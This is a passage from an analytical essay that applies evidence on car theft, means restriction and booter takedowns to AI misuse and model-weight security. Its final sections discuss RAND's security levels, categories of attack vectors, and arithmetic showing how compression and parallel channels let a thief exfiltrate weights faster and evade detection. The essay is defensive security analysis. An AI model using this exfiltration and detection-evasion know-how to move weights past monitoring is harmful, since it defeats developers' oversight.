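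Evidence from other countries fits this. Morgan and colleagues studied seven countries where immobilisers appeared between 1989 and 1992 but took eight to 14 years to reach half the cars on the road. In the five years after that point, thefts fell by 34 to 46 per cent in every country. In the five years before it, they had risen by 9 per cent in Sweden and Australia and fallen by a third in England and Wales. In Australia, thieves turned to cars between ten and 20 years old, and total thefts kept rising until 2001.

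The main rival explanation is that many kinds of crime were falling in these countries. In England and Wales, car theft began to fall in 1993, when fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles had an immobiliser, and burglary followed a similar path. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle thefts there to immobilisers.

Western Australia tried to get immobilisers into existing cars faster. From 1999, it required anyone buying a second-hand car less than 25 years old to have one fitted. By 2009, thefts there had fallen 64 per cent from their peak, while Australia as a whole took until 2013 to reach a 62 per cent fall. Thefts in the state may already have been falling before the rule, but thieves also changed their targets. By 2008, they most often took cars less than five years old in Western Australia, compared with cars 15 to 19 years old nationally.

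The immobiliser protected cheap cars best. Converted in the same way, the Dutch estimates show that thefts fell by about half for small cars but by only about 15 per cent for executive cars, which could be chance. Yet thieves wanted executive cars most, stealing them at about four times the rate of the smallest cars. Professionals could steal the keys or take the car away on a truck, and after about ten years some learned to reprogram its electronics. In England and Wales, a minority of thieves turned to burglary and robbery to get keys, which is malign displacement. Frontier model weights probably resemble executive cars more than small ones, and if so, the average effect of car security is too optimistic a guide to how well they can be protected.

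### Hidden trackers and advertised ones

The LOJACK transmitter can lead the police to a car thief or to the workshop that is breaking up the car for parts, but it does not stop the thief from driving off. The company puts no sticker on the car, because a thief who knew about the device might look for it.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, examined American cities where LOJACK went on sale from 1986. They treated any fall in thefts as a benefit to all car owners, because the device makes the car carrying it no safer from theft than other cars. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, gives the falls as 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach.

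These are large effects for a device that fewer than 2 per cent of vehicles typically had five years after LOJACK entered a market. But a few people commit many of the thefts. At 2 per cent coverage, someone who steals one car at random has a 2 per cent chance of taking one with a tracker, while someone who steals a hundred has an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.98^100). A workshop that handles hundreds of stolen cars runs an even greater risk.

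Morgan and colleagues doubt that LOJACK explains as much as this. In four of the ten states that got it early, vehicle theft had peaked before it arrived, and thefts in New York had already been falling for three years. Thefts in Miami kept rising for several years after it arrived. Boston is the best case for the device, because car theft there fell from 1986 while violent crime kept rising until 1991. LOJACK probably reduced theft in some cities, though perhaps by less than the full drop in thefts there.

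In Mexico, Ford became the only customer of the company selling the same technology. Mainly from 2002, Ford fitted the device free to new cars of certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) used insurers' records to compare thefts of each model in each state with that state's earlier trend. Thefts of the protected models fell by about half, and thefts of other cars in the same states did not change detectably. But in adjoining states without the service, thefts of the same Ford models more than doubled, and thefts of other cars rose by about a quarter.

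That working paper concluded that displacement had cancelled almost the whole gain. The published version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013), lowered its estimate of displacement to 18 per cent of the thefts prevented, a weighted displacement quotient of −0.18 with the neighbouring states as the buffer. The later figure is the one to use, but so large a revision shows how uncertain such estimates are.

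When trackers are hidden, a thief cannot tell which cars are safer to steal. When he knows that the Fords in one state have trackers, he can steal the same model in the next state and sell the same parts to the same buyers. Secrecy mattered even for the advertised cars. Owners had to pay for the service after the first year, and by the end of the second only about 40 per cent still subscribed, yet thefts of these cars stayed just as low because thieves could not tell which subscriptions had lapsed. The comparison between the countries is weaker evidence than an experiment, since their police forces and criminals also differ, but the pattern of thefts within Mexico is hard to explain any other way.

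### Chip payment cards

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds fixed data that a fraudster can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, which a copy of the stripe cannot do. British banks began replacing stripe-only cards in 2003, and by early 2006 shoppers generally had to enter a PIN. The banks kept the stripe so that customers could still use their cards in countries without chip readers.

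Losses to counterfeit British cards fell from about £130 million in 2004 to just under £100 million in 2006, according to annual figures from APACS, then the trade body for British payments, and its successors. They rose to about £170 million in 2008 because fraudsters copied the cards' magnetic stripes and used the copies abroad. Total fraud losses abroad on British cards rose from about £90 million in 2004 to about £230 million in 2008. As more countries adopted chips and banks got better at spotting foreign fraud, counterfeit losses fell to about £36 million in 2011.

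Fraud where nobody presents a card, such as online and telephone purchases, rose from about £150 million in 2004 to £330 million in 2008. It had already doubled between 2000 and 2004, before most shops used chips, though people often cite the later rise as displacement. Had it kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have reached about £310 million in 2008, which would make the chip responsible for something like a tenth of the later rise. Online spending also grew about twelvefold between 2000 and 2008, while this kind of fraud grew four and a half times, so growth in online shopping could explain the whole increase.

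The estimate of a tenth is rough, and displacement could have been larger. Banks were improving their checks on online purchases at the time, which would have hidden some displacement. There was also no similar country without chips to serve as a control. The movement of fraud abroad is much better evidence of displacement, because that fraud used the part of the card that the chip had left unprotected. Total card losses rose from about £505 million in 2004 to £610 million in 2008, then fell to £340 million by 2011.

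### Coverage, visibility and substitutes

| Case | Who had protection | Could thieves tell? | Nearest substitute | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West German steering locks | Every car within a year | Yes | Mopeds | Some theft, probably |
| British steering locks | New cars | Yes, by the car's age | Older cars | Risk to older cars nearly doubled |
| Dutch immobilisers | New cars, from 1995 to 1998 | Mostly, by age and number plate | Older cars | Risk to older cars up by about 30 per cent |
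| LOJACK in the United States | Fewer than 2 per cent of vehicles | No | No car known to be safe | Thefts fell among all cars |
| LOJACK in Mexico | Certain new Fords in four states | Yes | The same Fords in the next state | 18 per cent of the thefts prevented |
| British chip cards | Cards and shops in Britain | Yes | Foreign shops and cash machines | Losses abroad more than doubled by 2008 |

The effect of a visible measure depends heavily on how many targets have it. The speed of adoption matters too, because thieves can keep targeting whatever is still unprotected. Morgan and colleagues give the recent example of the activation lock, which Apple introduced in 2013 to make a stolen iPhone useless without its owner's password. Nearly 80 per cent of iPhones had the new software within three months. Thefts from the person in England and Wales, which had been rising by 7 per cent a year, fell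 by 24 per cent in the following year, while other kinds of theft changed little.

For model weights, coverage means the share of comparable models whose developers guard them well. If only one developer does so, it is in the same position as Ford was in four Mexican states. Since only a few companies train frontier models, they could in principle reach full coverage much faster than a country can replace its cars.

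The lesson about visibility is harder to apply to model weights. Hidden trackers deter car theft because professional thieves steal repeatedly, so even a low risk of being caught each time adds up. An intelligence service that needs to steal one set of weights would face that risk only once. A hidden safeguard at a few developers would probably deter a gang that tries many companies more than a state that plans one operation.

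Where thieves went next depended on what else would serve the same purpose. In Mexico, they went after the same models across the state border, and other cars nearby were apparently no substitute. For Dutch and British thieves who wanted an expensive new car, an old one would not do, so some went after the keys to new ones. Likewise, a thief after model weights has a good substitute only if a rival's model is nearly as strong. Encryption that makes stolen weights unusable would work more like the activation lock, because it would lower the value of the theft however the thief got in.

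## What happened when means of harm were taken away

Someone who intends harm usually wants a tool, unlike a car thief, who wants the car itself. Taking a tool out of circulation is the closest parallel to removing a dangerous capability from an AI model. Governments and companies have done this several times, with results ranging from thousands of lives saved to people switching to something deadlier.

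### Coal gas in Britain

In the 1950s most British homes used gas made from coal. It contained carbon monoxide, which was involved in about half of all suicides in England and Wales. From 1958 the gas industry gradually removed the carbon monoxide, and natural gas later replaced coal gas. The industry did this to save money, not to prevent suicide, and the change reached every home on the network. It is a good natural experiment because its timing was unrelated to trends in suicide.

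Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, found that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40 per cent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. They argued that if removing one opportunity stops many people from acting on so strong a motive, it should also prevent many crimes, since most criminals are less deeply motivated.

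Other explanations for the fall do not fit well. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, showed that gas suicides fell in every age and sex group as the carbon monoxide content fell, and he judged that neither better psychiatric services nor voluntary agencies could have had such an effect. Unemployment also rose between 1962 and 1971, which in Britain had previously gone with more suicides, as Kreitman and Platt note in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*. Suicides by other methods followed unemployment closely, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980, so some of the increase in those suicides probably had nothing to do with gas.

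The estimated amount of substitution depends on the years compared. Lester's *Controlling Crime Facilitators* gives counts for 1958 and 1977. Gas suicides fell from 2,637 to eight, while suicides by all other methods rose from 2,661 to 3,936. If that whole rise was substitution, it offset 48 per cent of the fall in gas suicides. Between 1963 and 1975, however, suicides by other methods rose by only about 250, roughly a tenth of the fall in gas suicides. The 48 per cent is probably an upper limit, because the population and unemployment were both growing.

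Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel (2000), in *Method availability and the prevention of suicide*, re-analysed the records for 1950 to 1975 and found substitution mainly among women and younger men. In these groups, a rise in deaths by one other method partly offset the gain, though deaths by any other method did not rise immediately. Among older men, deaths by that method rose only slightly, and deaths by all the others fell. Doctors gave older men easier access to that method than younger men had, so access alone does not explain who switched.

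Scotland and the Netherlands had less encouraging results. In Scotland, gas suicides fell by 4.0 per 100,000 people between 1962 and 1975, but total suicides fell by only 0.9, according to rates collected in *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021). Suicides by other methods therefore rose by about three quarters as much as gas suicides fell. In the Netherlands, total suicides rose by 31 per cent. Clarke and Mayhew argued that suicide was already increasing in both countries and that this hid the benefit. Their argument has some force for the Netherlands, where suicides by other methods rose by 34 per million people and gas suicides fell by less than 14, so even complete substitution would explain only 40 per cent of the rise in other methods. But when Lester ran regressions for the two countries, he found signs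 of substitution in the Netherlands and none in Scotland.

Lim and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of restrictions on poisons in 26 countries and found no general pattern of substitution. Across 29 restrictions, the median change was a fall of 1.18 deaths per 100,000 from the restricted poison, while deaths by other methods hardly changed. They also fitted a line relating the two changes, which would have a slope of −1 if every prevented death had been replaced by a death from another method. The slope was −0.06, with a margin of error from −0.25 to 0.14. This second test is weaker than it looks because deaths by other methods change for many unrelated reasons, and using those changes as the predictor flattens the line. Judging by the spread of the reported changes, even complete substitution might have given a slope of only about −0.2.

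Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 systematic reviews and rated 12 of them critically low in quality, but still concluded that several kinds of restriction work. Lim and colleagues cite a result in which physical barriers at particular sites displaced some deaths but reduced the total. Deaths fell by 86 per cent at sites with barriers and rose by 44 per cent at sites without them, for a net fall of 28 per cent.

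Few people switched to another method, mainly because the motive seldom lasts. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains that a suicidal crisis is usually short and that people tend to prefer a particular means, so an obstacle often delays them until the danger has passed. When someone does switch, the new method may be less lethal, which means more people survive. Clarke and Mayhew add that people use a method only if they find it neither too difficult nor repugnant, so many did not consider the other means available in every British home.

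Two findings in Lim and colleagues' review matter for AI. First, restrictions on gas worked consistently, which they attribute to complete and fairly quick coverage. Measures that applied only to newly made products had mixed results, as steering locks on new cars did. Second, banning dangerous pesticides reduced deaths more often than licensing their buyers did. In Britain and Ireland, recorded deaths from one pesticide rose after the government began requiring a licence, although the numbers were small. Removing a means of harm may therefore work better than vetting the people who seek it, at least where they can get round the vetting.

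### The OxyContin reformulation

OxyContin is a strong opioid painkiller that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Each pill held a large dose meant to last twelve hours, but a user who crushed the pill could take it all at once. In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original pill and replaced it with one that was hard to crush. The new pill relieved pain as before and cost the same. In situational crime prevention this is benefit denial, because the change left the product on sale but removed the feature that people misused.

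Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years heroin deaths rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, having been almost flat for a decade. To find out whether the new pill was responsible, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. Misuse before 2010 had ranged from 0.26 per cent of the population in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island, and the change should have had most effect where misuse had been most common. They estimated:

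heroin deaths in state *s* and year *t* = α(*s*) + γ(*t*) + δ(*t*) × earlier misuse in *s* + error

α removes lasting differences between states, and γ removes national trends. δ is the number of additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people a state had in a given year, compared with 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse.

Before 2010 δ was close to zero, meaning that heroin deaths had followed similar trends in high-misuse and low-misuse states. It then rose, and by 2013 each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with 2.2 more heroin deaths per 100,000, or 3.6 after controlling for misuse of painkillers in general. Alpert and colleagues concluded that the new pill might account for as much as 80 per cent of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no effect on total overdose deaths, because the rise in heroin deaths was largely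 offset by a fall in other opioid deaths.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached the same view from the timing. They used a statistical method to find when monthly trends changed. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. None of the seven other opioids tracked by the Drug Enforcement Administration turned down in that quarter, which is evidence against a general crackdown as the cause. Heroin deaths rose fastest in states that had both heavy oxycodone use and an established heroin market. They estimated that for each opioid death the new pill prevented, there was one additional heroin death.

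The number of people who switched need not have been large to cancel the whole gain. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in which a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those, or 23 per cent of the sample, had moved to heroin. If heroin kills its users a little over four times as often as OxyContin did, that share would be enough. The respondents came from treatment programmes, so the share may differ among users generally.

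Zhang and Guth (2021), in *The OxyContin Reformulation Revisited*, dispute that OxyContin users went straight to heroin. They used a federal record of every pain pill sold, which earlier researchers lacked and which became public after *The Washington Post* won a court order. OxyContin made up only 3 per cent of the oxycodone pills sold between 2006 and 2012, and about 20 per cent by strength. Most of the rest were generic pills that could still be crushed. Zhang and Guth calculate that generic oxycodone replaced about 68 per cent of the lost OxyContin sales in metropolitan areas with much OxyContin misuse. Heroin deaths later rose in places with heavy exposure to generic oxycodone, but the rise was not statistically significant until 2012. When they left generic pills out of the analysis, they reproduced the earlier result.

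*Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, by Graham, de New and colleagues, partly reconciles the earlier findings. It found that many users moved first to Opana ER, another high-dose opioid pill, and that a second group turned to heroin after Opana ER's maker reformulated it in February 2012. This would help explain why Zhang and Guth see heroin deaths rise late. Graham and colleagues estimate that if both pills had changed at once, heroin deaths between 2009 and 2016 would have been up to 33 per cent lower and all opioid deaths up to 44 per cent lower. Extending the restriction to the nearest substitute could therefore have saved many lives, though nobody tried this policy.

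None of these teams found that the new pill on its own reduced total overdose deaths, but there is still dispute over whether it made things worse. Its defenders expected a delayed benefit because fewer people would become dependent. *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (Powell and Pacula, 2020) followed the states to 2017 and found no sign of that benefit. First-time admissions for heroin treatment kept rising in the states that had misused OxyContin most. From 2013, those states also had a steep rise in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid that dealers mixed into heroin and later into cocaine. A state one standard deviation above average in earlier OxyContin misuse had about 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017.

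Powell and Pacula explain the long-run finding by arguing that the new pill enlarged the illegal market and dealers then changed what they sold to it. This finding is less certain than the short-run one because geography could account for part of the pattern. Fentanyl spread first in the eastern states, where dealers sold a powder heroin that is easy to mix with it.

Users also switched to heroin when restrictions covered more than one pill. In *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021) studied state databases that let doctors see what opioids a patient already receives. Doctors prescribed to fewer people, but long-term users found prescribers in other states or took up heroin, and the extra heroin overdoses offset the gains.

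### Methamphetamine precursors

Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin and withdrew the old pill everywhere at once, so all the adaptation came from users. In a wholly illegal market, producers adapt as well. The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) studied an example in *The War on Drugs*. In mid-1995, American authorities shut down two companies that supplied more than half of the precursor chemicals for methamphetamine.

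Dobkin and Nicosia traced the operation's effects through prices, purity, hospital records and arrests, mostly in California. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity and admissions returned to nearly their old levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially. If the effect on hospital admissions faded steadily from 50 per cent to nothing over those 18 months, the operation prevented about as many admissions as would normally occur in four or five months.

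Alpert and colleagues argue that such effects were short-lived because producers could switch from regulated ingredients to unregulated ones. A later study by Dobkin, Nicosia and a colleague looked at state laws that restricted sales of cold medicines containing a precursor. The number of small laboratories fell by about a third, but the researchers could not detect any change in methamphetamine use. The most likely reason is that larger producers, including some in Mexico, made up the difference. A restriction that stops small producers can therefore look successful if judged by the number of laboratories but not by the number of patients.

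### Booter services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booter services sell these attacks, often for a few tens of dollars a month, to customers who could not carry one out themselves. They are the case closest to AI misuse because an online service supplies the skill its customer lacks. The police have closed many of them.

*Booting the Booters* (Ben Collier, Richard Clayton and colleagues, 2019) matched five years of attack records to the dates of police action against booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. Publicity about court cases had no consistent effect. Closing a single service reduced attacks significantly but briefly, while broader disruption had a longer effect. Attacks fell for 13 weeks after Hack Forums, a website where many booters advertised, closed its booter market. In December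 2018 the FBI seized a group of booter sites and made arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. British police also tried a cheaper measure, buying search advertisements that warned people looking for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. In Clarke's classification, such warnings remove an excuse and raise the perceived risk.

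*Assessing the Aftermath* (Anh Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a larger international operation that began in December 2022 and seized sites in two waves. More than half of the services seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all those seized in the second came back, typically within two days. Their new web addresses closely resembled the old ones. The returning sites lost 80 to 90 per cent of their visitors, so familiar names had helped to attract users. Even so, total attacks fell by only 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave and hardly at all after the second, and the effect was over within about six weeks. At that rate, the first wave prevented between one and two and a half weeks' worth of attacks.

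Vu and colleagues also read operators' and customers' chat channels and found that some operators left the business and users felt less safe, effects that a six-week count of attacks would not capture. The market recovered quickly because the services were nearly interchangeable. A customer who found one site closed could find another in a minute, and operators could copy their software to a new address. Most customers were not very determined to attack anyone, so removing a means of harm may not have a lasting effect even on weakly motivated people when a substitute is this easy to find.

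### Airport screening

All the cases so far concern individuals or small traders. The main evidence on organised groups with a cause comes from hijackings. Clarke's evidence that airport screening deterred even determined people is based only on counts of hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) asked what terrorists did instead of hijacking planes.

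They took quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack between 1968 and 1988 and modelled them together. In simplified form the model is:

x(*t*) = a + A·x(*t* − 1) + b·P(*t*) + error

Here x(*t*) is the list of counts for each kind of attack in a quarter, and A describes how each count depends on all the counts in the previous quarter. P is 0 before metal detectors arrived in January 1973 and 1 afterwards. The list b has one number for each kind of attack. A negative number for hijackings and a positive one for another kind indicate substitution. Enders and Sandler found that hijackings fell and other hostage-takings, which metal detectors do not impede, rose. Fortifying American embassies similarly reduced attacks on the buildings but increased assassinations.

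A model of this kind has no control group, so anything else that changed around 1973 would look like an effect of the detectors. Many kinds of terrorism were growing in the 1970s. The fall in hijackings is much better established than the size of the increase in other attacks. For a 2006 systematic review, the criminologist Cynthia Lum and two colleagues searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations that met a moderate standard. The review supported both of Enders and Sandler's findings, but it relied heavily on studies by the same two economists.

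Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero divided hijackers by motive in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005). Many hijackers in the late 1960s wanted a flight to Cuba or a ransom, and some security measures significantly reduced attempts by these hijackers, but there was no significant reduction in hijackings by terrorists. This undercuts Clarke's use of the case, because much of the fall in hijackings was among people with ordinary motives. It also complicates Enders and Sandler's account, in which terrorists gave up hijacking for something else. One possible explanation is that terrorists chose airports where screening was still poor, which would be displacement by place.

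Screening also worked for only a limited time against the most determined groups. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried short blades that the rules then allowed on board, and they exploited the fact that crews were trained to expect hijackers who wanted to negotiate.

### Motive, substitutes and time

Whether a removal does good depends on how many people switch and what they switch to. Let *R* be the harm that users of a tool would have done with it, *s* the share of them who turn to something else, and *h* the harm a switcher then does relative to what he would have done before. The net effect is:

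harm prevented = *R* × (1 − *s* × *h*)

Removing a means of harm helps as long as *s* × *h* is below 1, where *s* is the share of people who switch to another means and *h* is the harm done by the new means relative to the old. For coal gas in England and Wales, the product was at most about 0.5. For OxyContin, it was about 1 in the first few years on Evans and colleagues' figures, and higher by 2017 if Powell and Pacula are right. Theft rarely raises this problem, because a thief who takes an older car does no more damage than before. Tools differ more widely in the harm they do.

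A motive's strength affects *s*, but its duration seems to matter more than its intensity. Suicidal despair is as intense as any motive, but it usually passes, and few people switched to another method. An addict's need returns every day, and a terrorist group's cause persists. The closeness of the substitute matters at least as much as the motive's duration, which explains why casual booter customers, who had little at stake, were soon attacking people again.

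Both *s* and *h* change over time. Methamphetamine producers needed months to replace their suppliers, booters needed days, and fentanyl reached the heroin market about three years after the new pill and raised *h* sharply. The gas change was unusual because no supplier had an interest in keeping the poison in the pipes or in selling a replacement.

Paul Ekblom, a crime prevention researcher who worked at the Home Office, centred his theory on adaptation in the late 1990s. He compared offenders and designers to predators and prey, which evolve in response to each other, and offenders to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. On this view, every successful measure becomes less effective once offenders study it, as the immobiliser did when thieves learned to reprogram it. Ekblom advised designers to expect this, to have the next measure ready before the present one fails, and to vary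 their defences so that one discovery does not defeat them all.

One inference from these cases is that, for AI, the available substitute matters more than how well the removal is done. A person planning an attack over months has a lasting motive, unlike most of the people whom the gas change saved. If he can download another model with the same skill, he resembles the booter customer, and if that model has no monitoring, *h* may exceed 1 because nobody will notice what he is doing.

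## Protecting model weights from theft

Frontier model weights are worth stealing because training a model is expensive and running a copy is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), or about two thirds of a cent per thousand words. (RAND prints the second figure as the price of a single word, which is inconsistent with its other numbers.) At that rate, GPT-4's estimated training cost would pay for nearly 12 trillion words.

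A thief also escapes every safeguard that runs on the developer's computers. To run the model, he needs the weights, the hardware, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. He may be able to infer it from the weights.

RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many staff need to know it. Training data often come from public sources. But a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few of the people who work with the model need to read the whole file. The file's size makes it hard to carry away, like the silver cubes of Clarke's Californian mine.

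### The leaks of 2023 and 2024

RAND counted one permanent leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, or two on a looser reading. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to belong to Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed copy.

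In both cases, the developer had given the file to outsiders, and one of them passed it on. Nobody broke into a network, so stronger security on Meta's or Mistral's own systems would have made no difference. Giving the file to fewer people might have prevented the leaks. Neither company could recover its model afterwards, because each download made another copy.

Two cases are too few to show how thieves usually work, and they are not a fair sample. The public knows about them because the leakers wanted everyone to have the models. A thief who wanted a model for private use would have no reason to announce the theft, and the developer might never find out.

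### RAND's scale

To build its framework, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such companies before. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to reach the weights and copy them, in nine categories:

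- running unauthorised code
- compromising credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- less obvious ways into data or networks
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribing or pressuring staff

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that somebody had used the vector in a real attack on a digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public.

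The framework sorts attackers into five grades of "operational capacity" according to the people, time and money behind an operation, and matches each grade to a security level.

| Attacker | Roughly comparable to | Level that would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
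| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector would be for each grade of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The published scores are rounded averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. This method finds errors, but the scores are still informed opinion about attacks that have mostly not happened yet, not measured success rates of the kind that car theft records allow.

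The scale assumes that a blocked attacker will try another method, so a developer does not reach a level by closing only most of the routes open to that grade of attacker. If an attacker could try all 38 vectors, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, he would get the weights 86 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^38). Real attacks are not independent, and most need several steps to work in turn, which helps the defender. But the calculation shows why stopping nearly every method can still leave the weights exposed.

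The top two levels also matter because, by these figures, theft stays cheaper than training until the developer can withstand most routine state operations. Such an operation costs up to $10 million. Even if only one in ten succeeded, each stolen model would cost up to about $100 million, half the estimated cost of training Gemini Ultra.

These grades date from 2024, and AI may since have changed what attackers can do with a given budget. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a competitor's model. Breaking in is only one step in stealing weights, but if small teams can now do what once took larger ones, a developer's security level can fall even if its defences stay the same.

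### What the protective measures do

RAND describes a benchmark set of measures for each security level, but they make more sense to a criminologist when sorted by how they work.

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights, on fewer systems, and let fewer people reach them. This removes targets and reduces the number of people who could leak the weights, as people with access to LLaMA and Mistral models did. Commercial pressure works against this, because a developer that sells its model widely has to run copies in many places. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, notes that the number of places to attack grows as Anthropic adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

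Another measure is an interface that lets staff use a model without letting them copy it. A researcher can run experiments and see results but has no command that returns the whole file. RAND introduces such interfaces at SL3. They work because most jobs don't require reading all the weights, but the people who maintain the underlying systems may still have access to them.

Monitoring and decoys raise the risk of getting caught. A decoy is a false set of weights that no employee has a reason to open, so anyone who opens it gives himself away. Like a hidden car tracker, it works only if thieves cannot detect it. But a decoy, unlike a tracker, has a fair chance of catching someone who steals only once, because a thief searching a network for the real weights may open several wrong files first.

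Hardware-bound encryption keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of an approved chip, so a copy taken elsewhere is useless. This is a form of benefit denial, like an engine immobiliser. It protects against disgruntled employees as well as hackers, provided that neither can get the keys. But it makes the developer depend on the chip maker and exposes the developer to the chip maker's security flaws. It also doesn't prevent unauthorised use of the model where it is hosted. In April 2026, for example, contractors at outside vendors gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview without accessing the weights.

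### Limiting how fast data can leave

The limit on outgoing data needs more explanation because its value depends on arithmetic. A file of *S* bytes that leaves through *n* channels, each carrying *r* bits per second, after compression by a factor *k*, takes

*t* = 8*S* / (*k* × *n* × *r*) seconds.

A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits. Transferring it over a single connection takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

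Compression shortens both transfer times. Developers routinely store weights with fewer digits to make models cheaper to run, usually with some loss of quality, and a thief can do the same. Cutting each number from 16 bits to four shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. Sending the file over parallel channels shortens the transfer further.

| How the file leaves | At 1 gigabit per second per channel | At 1 megabit per second per channel |
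|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed, one channel | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| A quarter of the size, one channel | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the size, ten channels | 7 minutes | 4.6 days |

So a limit that seems to delay a theft by six months may delay it by less than a week. Compression and parallel channels both speed up the theft, but compression also makes it harder to detect. Suppose the developer has a 2 per cent chance each day of noticing each leaking channel. A thief who takes the uncompressed file through one channel over 185 days escapes notice about 2 per cent of the time (0.98^185). Compressing the file to a quarter of its size cuts the time to 46 days and raises his chance to 39 per cent. Spreading the compressed file over ten channels leaves his chance at 39 per cent, because ten channels for 4.6 days give the developer as many opportunities to notice as one channel for 46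 days. His chance would be higher if the same gap in monitoring hid all ten channels.

The rate limit therefore makes one theft more like a long series of thefts. A state that could otherwise take the weights in a night has to go undetected for weeks, and a small daily risk of detection adds up over that time. If nobody is monitoring for theft, the limit only delays the loss.

A limit on outgoing data also has to let the model's answers through. If a developer sends its customers a trillion tokens a day at about four bytes each, that is 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the model in the example. A single 1-megabit connection could not carry that much, so the developer would have to either set a limit for each group of machines or set tight limits on every connection except those that carry answers, and watch those closely. With a limit on each group, a thief who wants to copy the weights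 faster has to break into more groups, and each break-in is another chance to catch the thief.

Anthropic reports using such limits, which are among the ten controls it lists in the August report, according to rud.is. Others include two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of the only programs allowed to run, hardware keys for logging in, and hourly renewal of powerful cloud accounts. Most harden the target, and none would make a stolen copy useless. The public version omits the caveats on six of the controls without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how tight the bandwidth limit is.

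### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. According to Faisal (2026), two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and the government should require it.

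Anthropic disputed the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise rating, because outside assessors may miss controls that a company doesn't disclose, though they may equally miss weaknesses that only insiders know. But the objection matters to whether Anthropic is at SL3 or just under it, not to whether it could stop a capable state, which the company has already answered.

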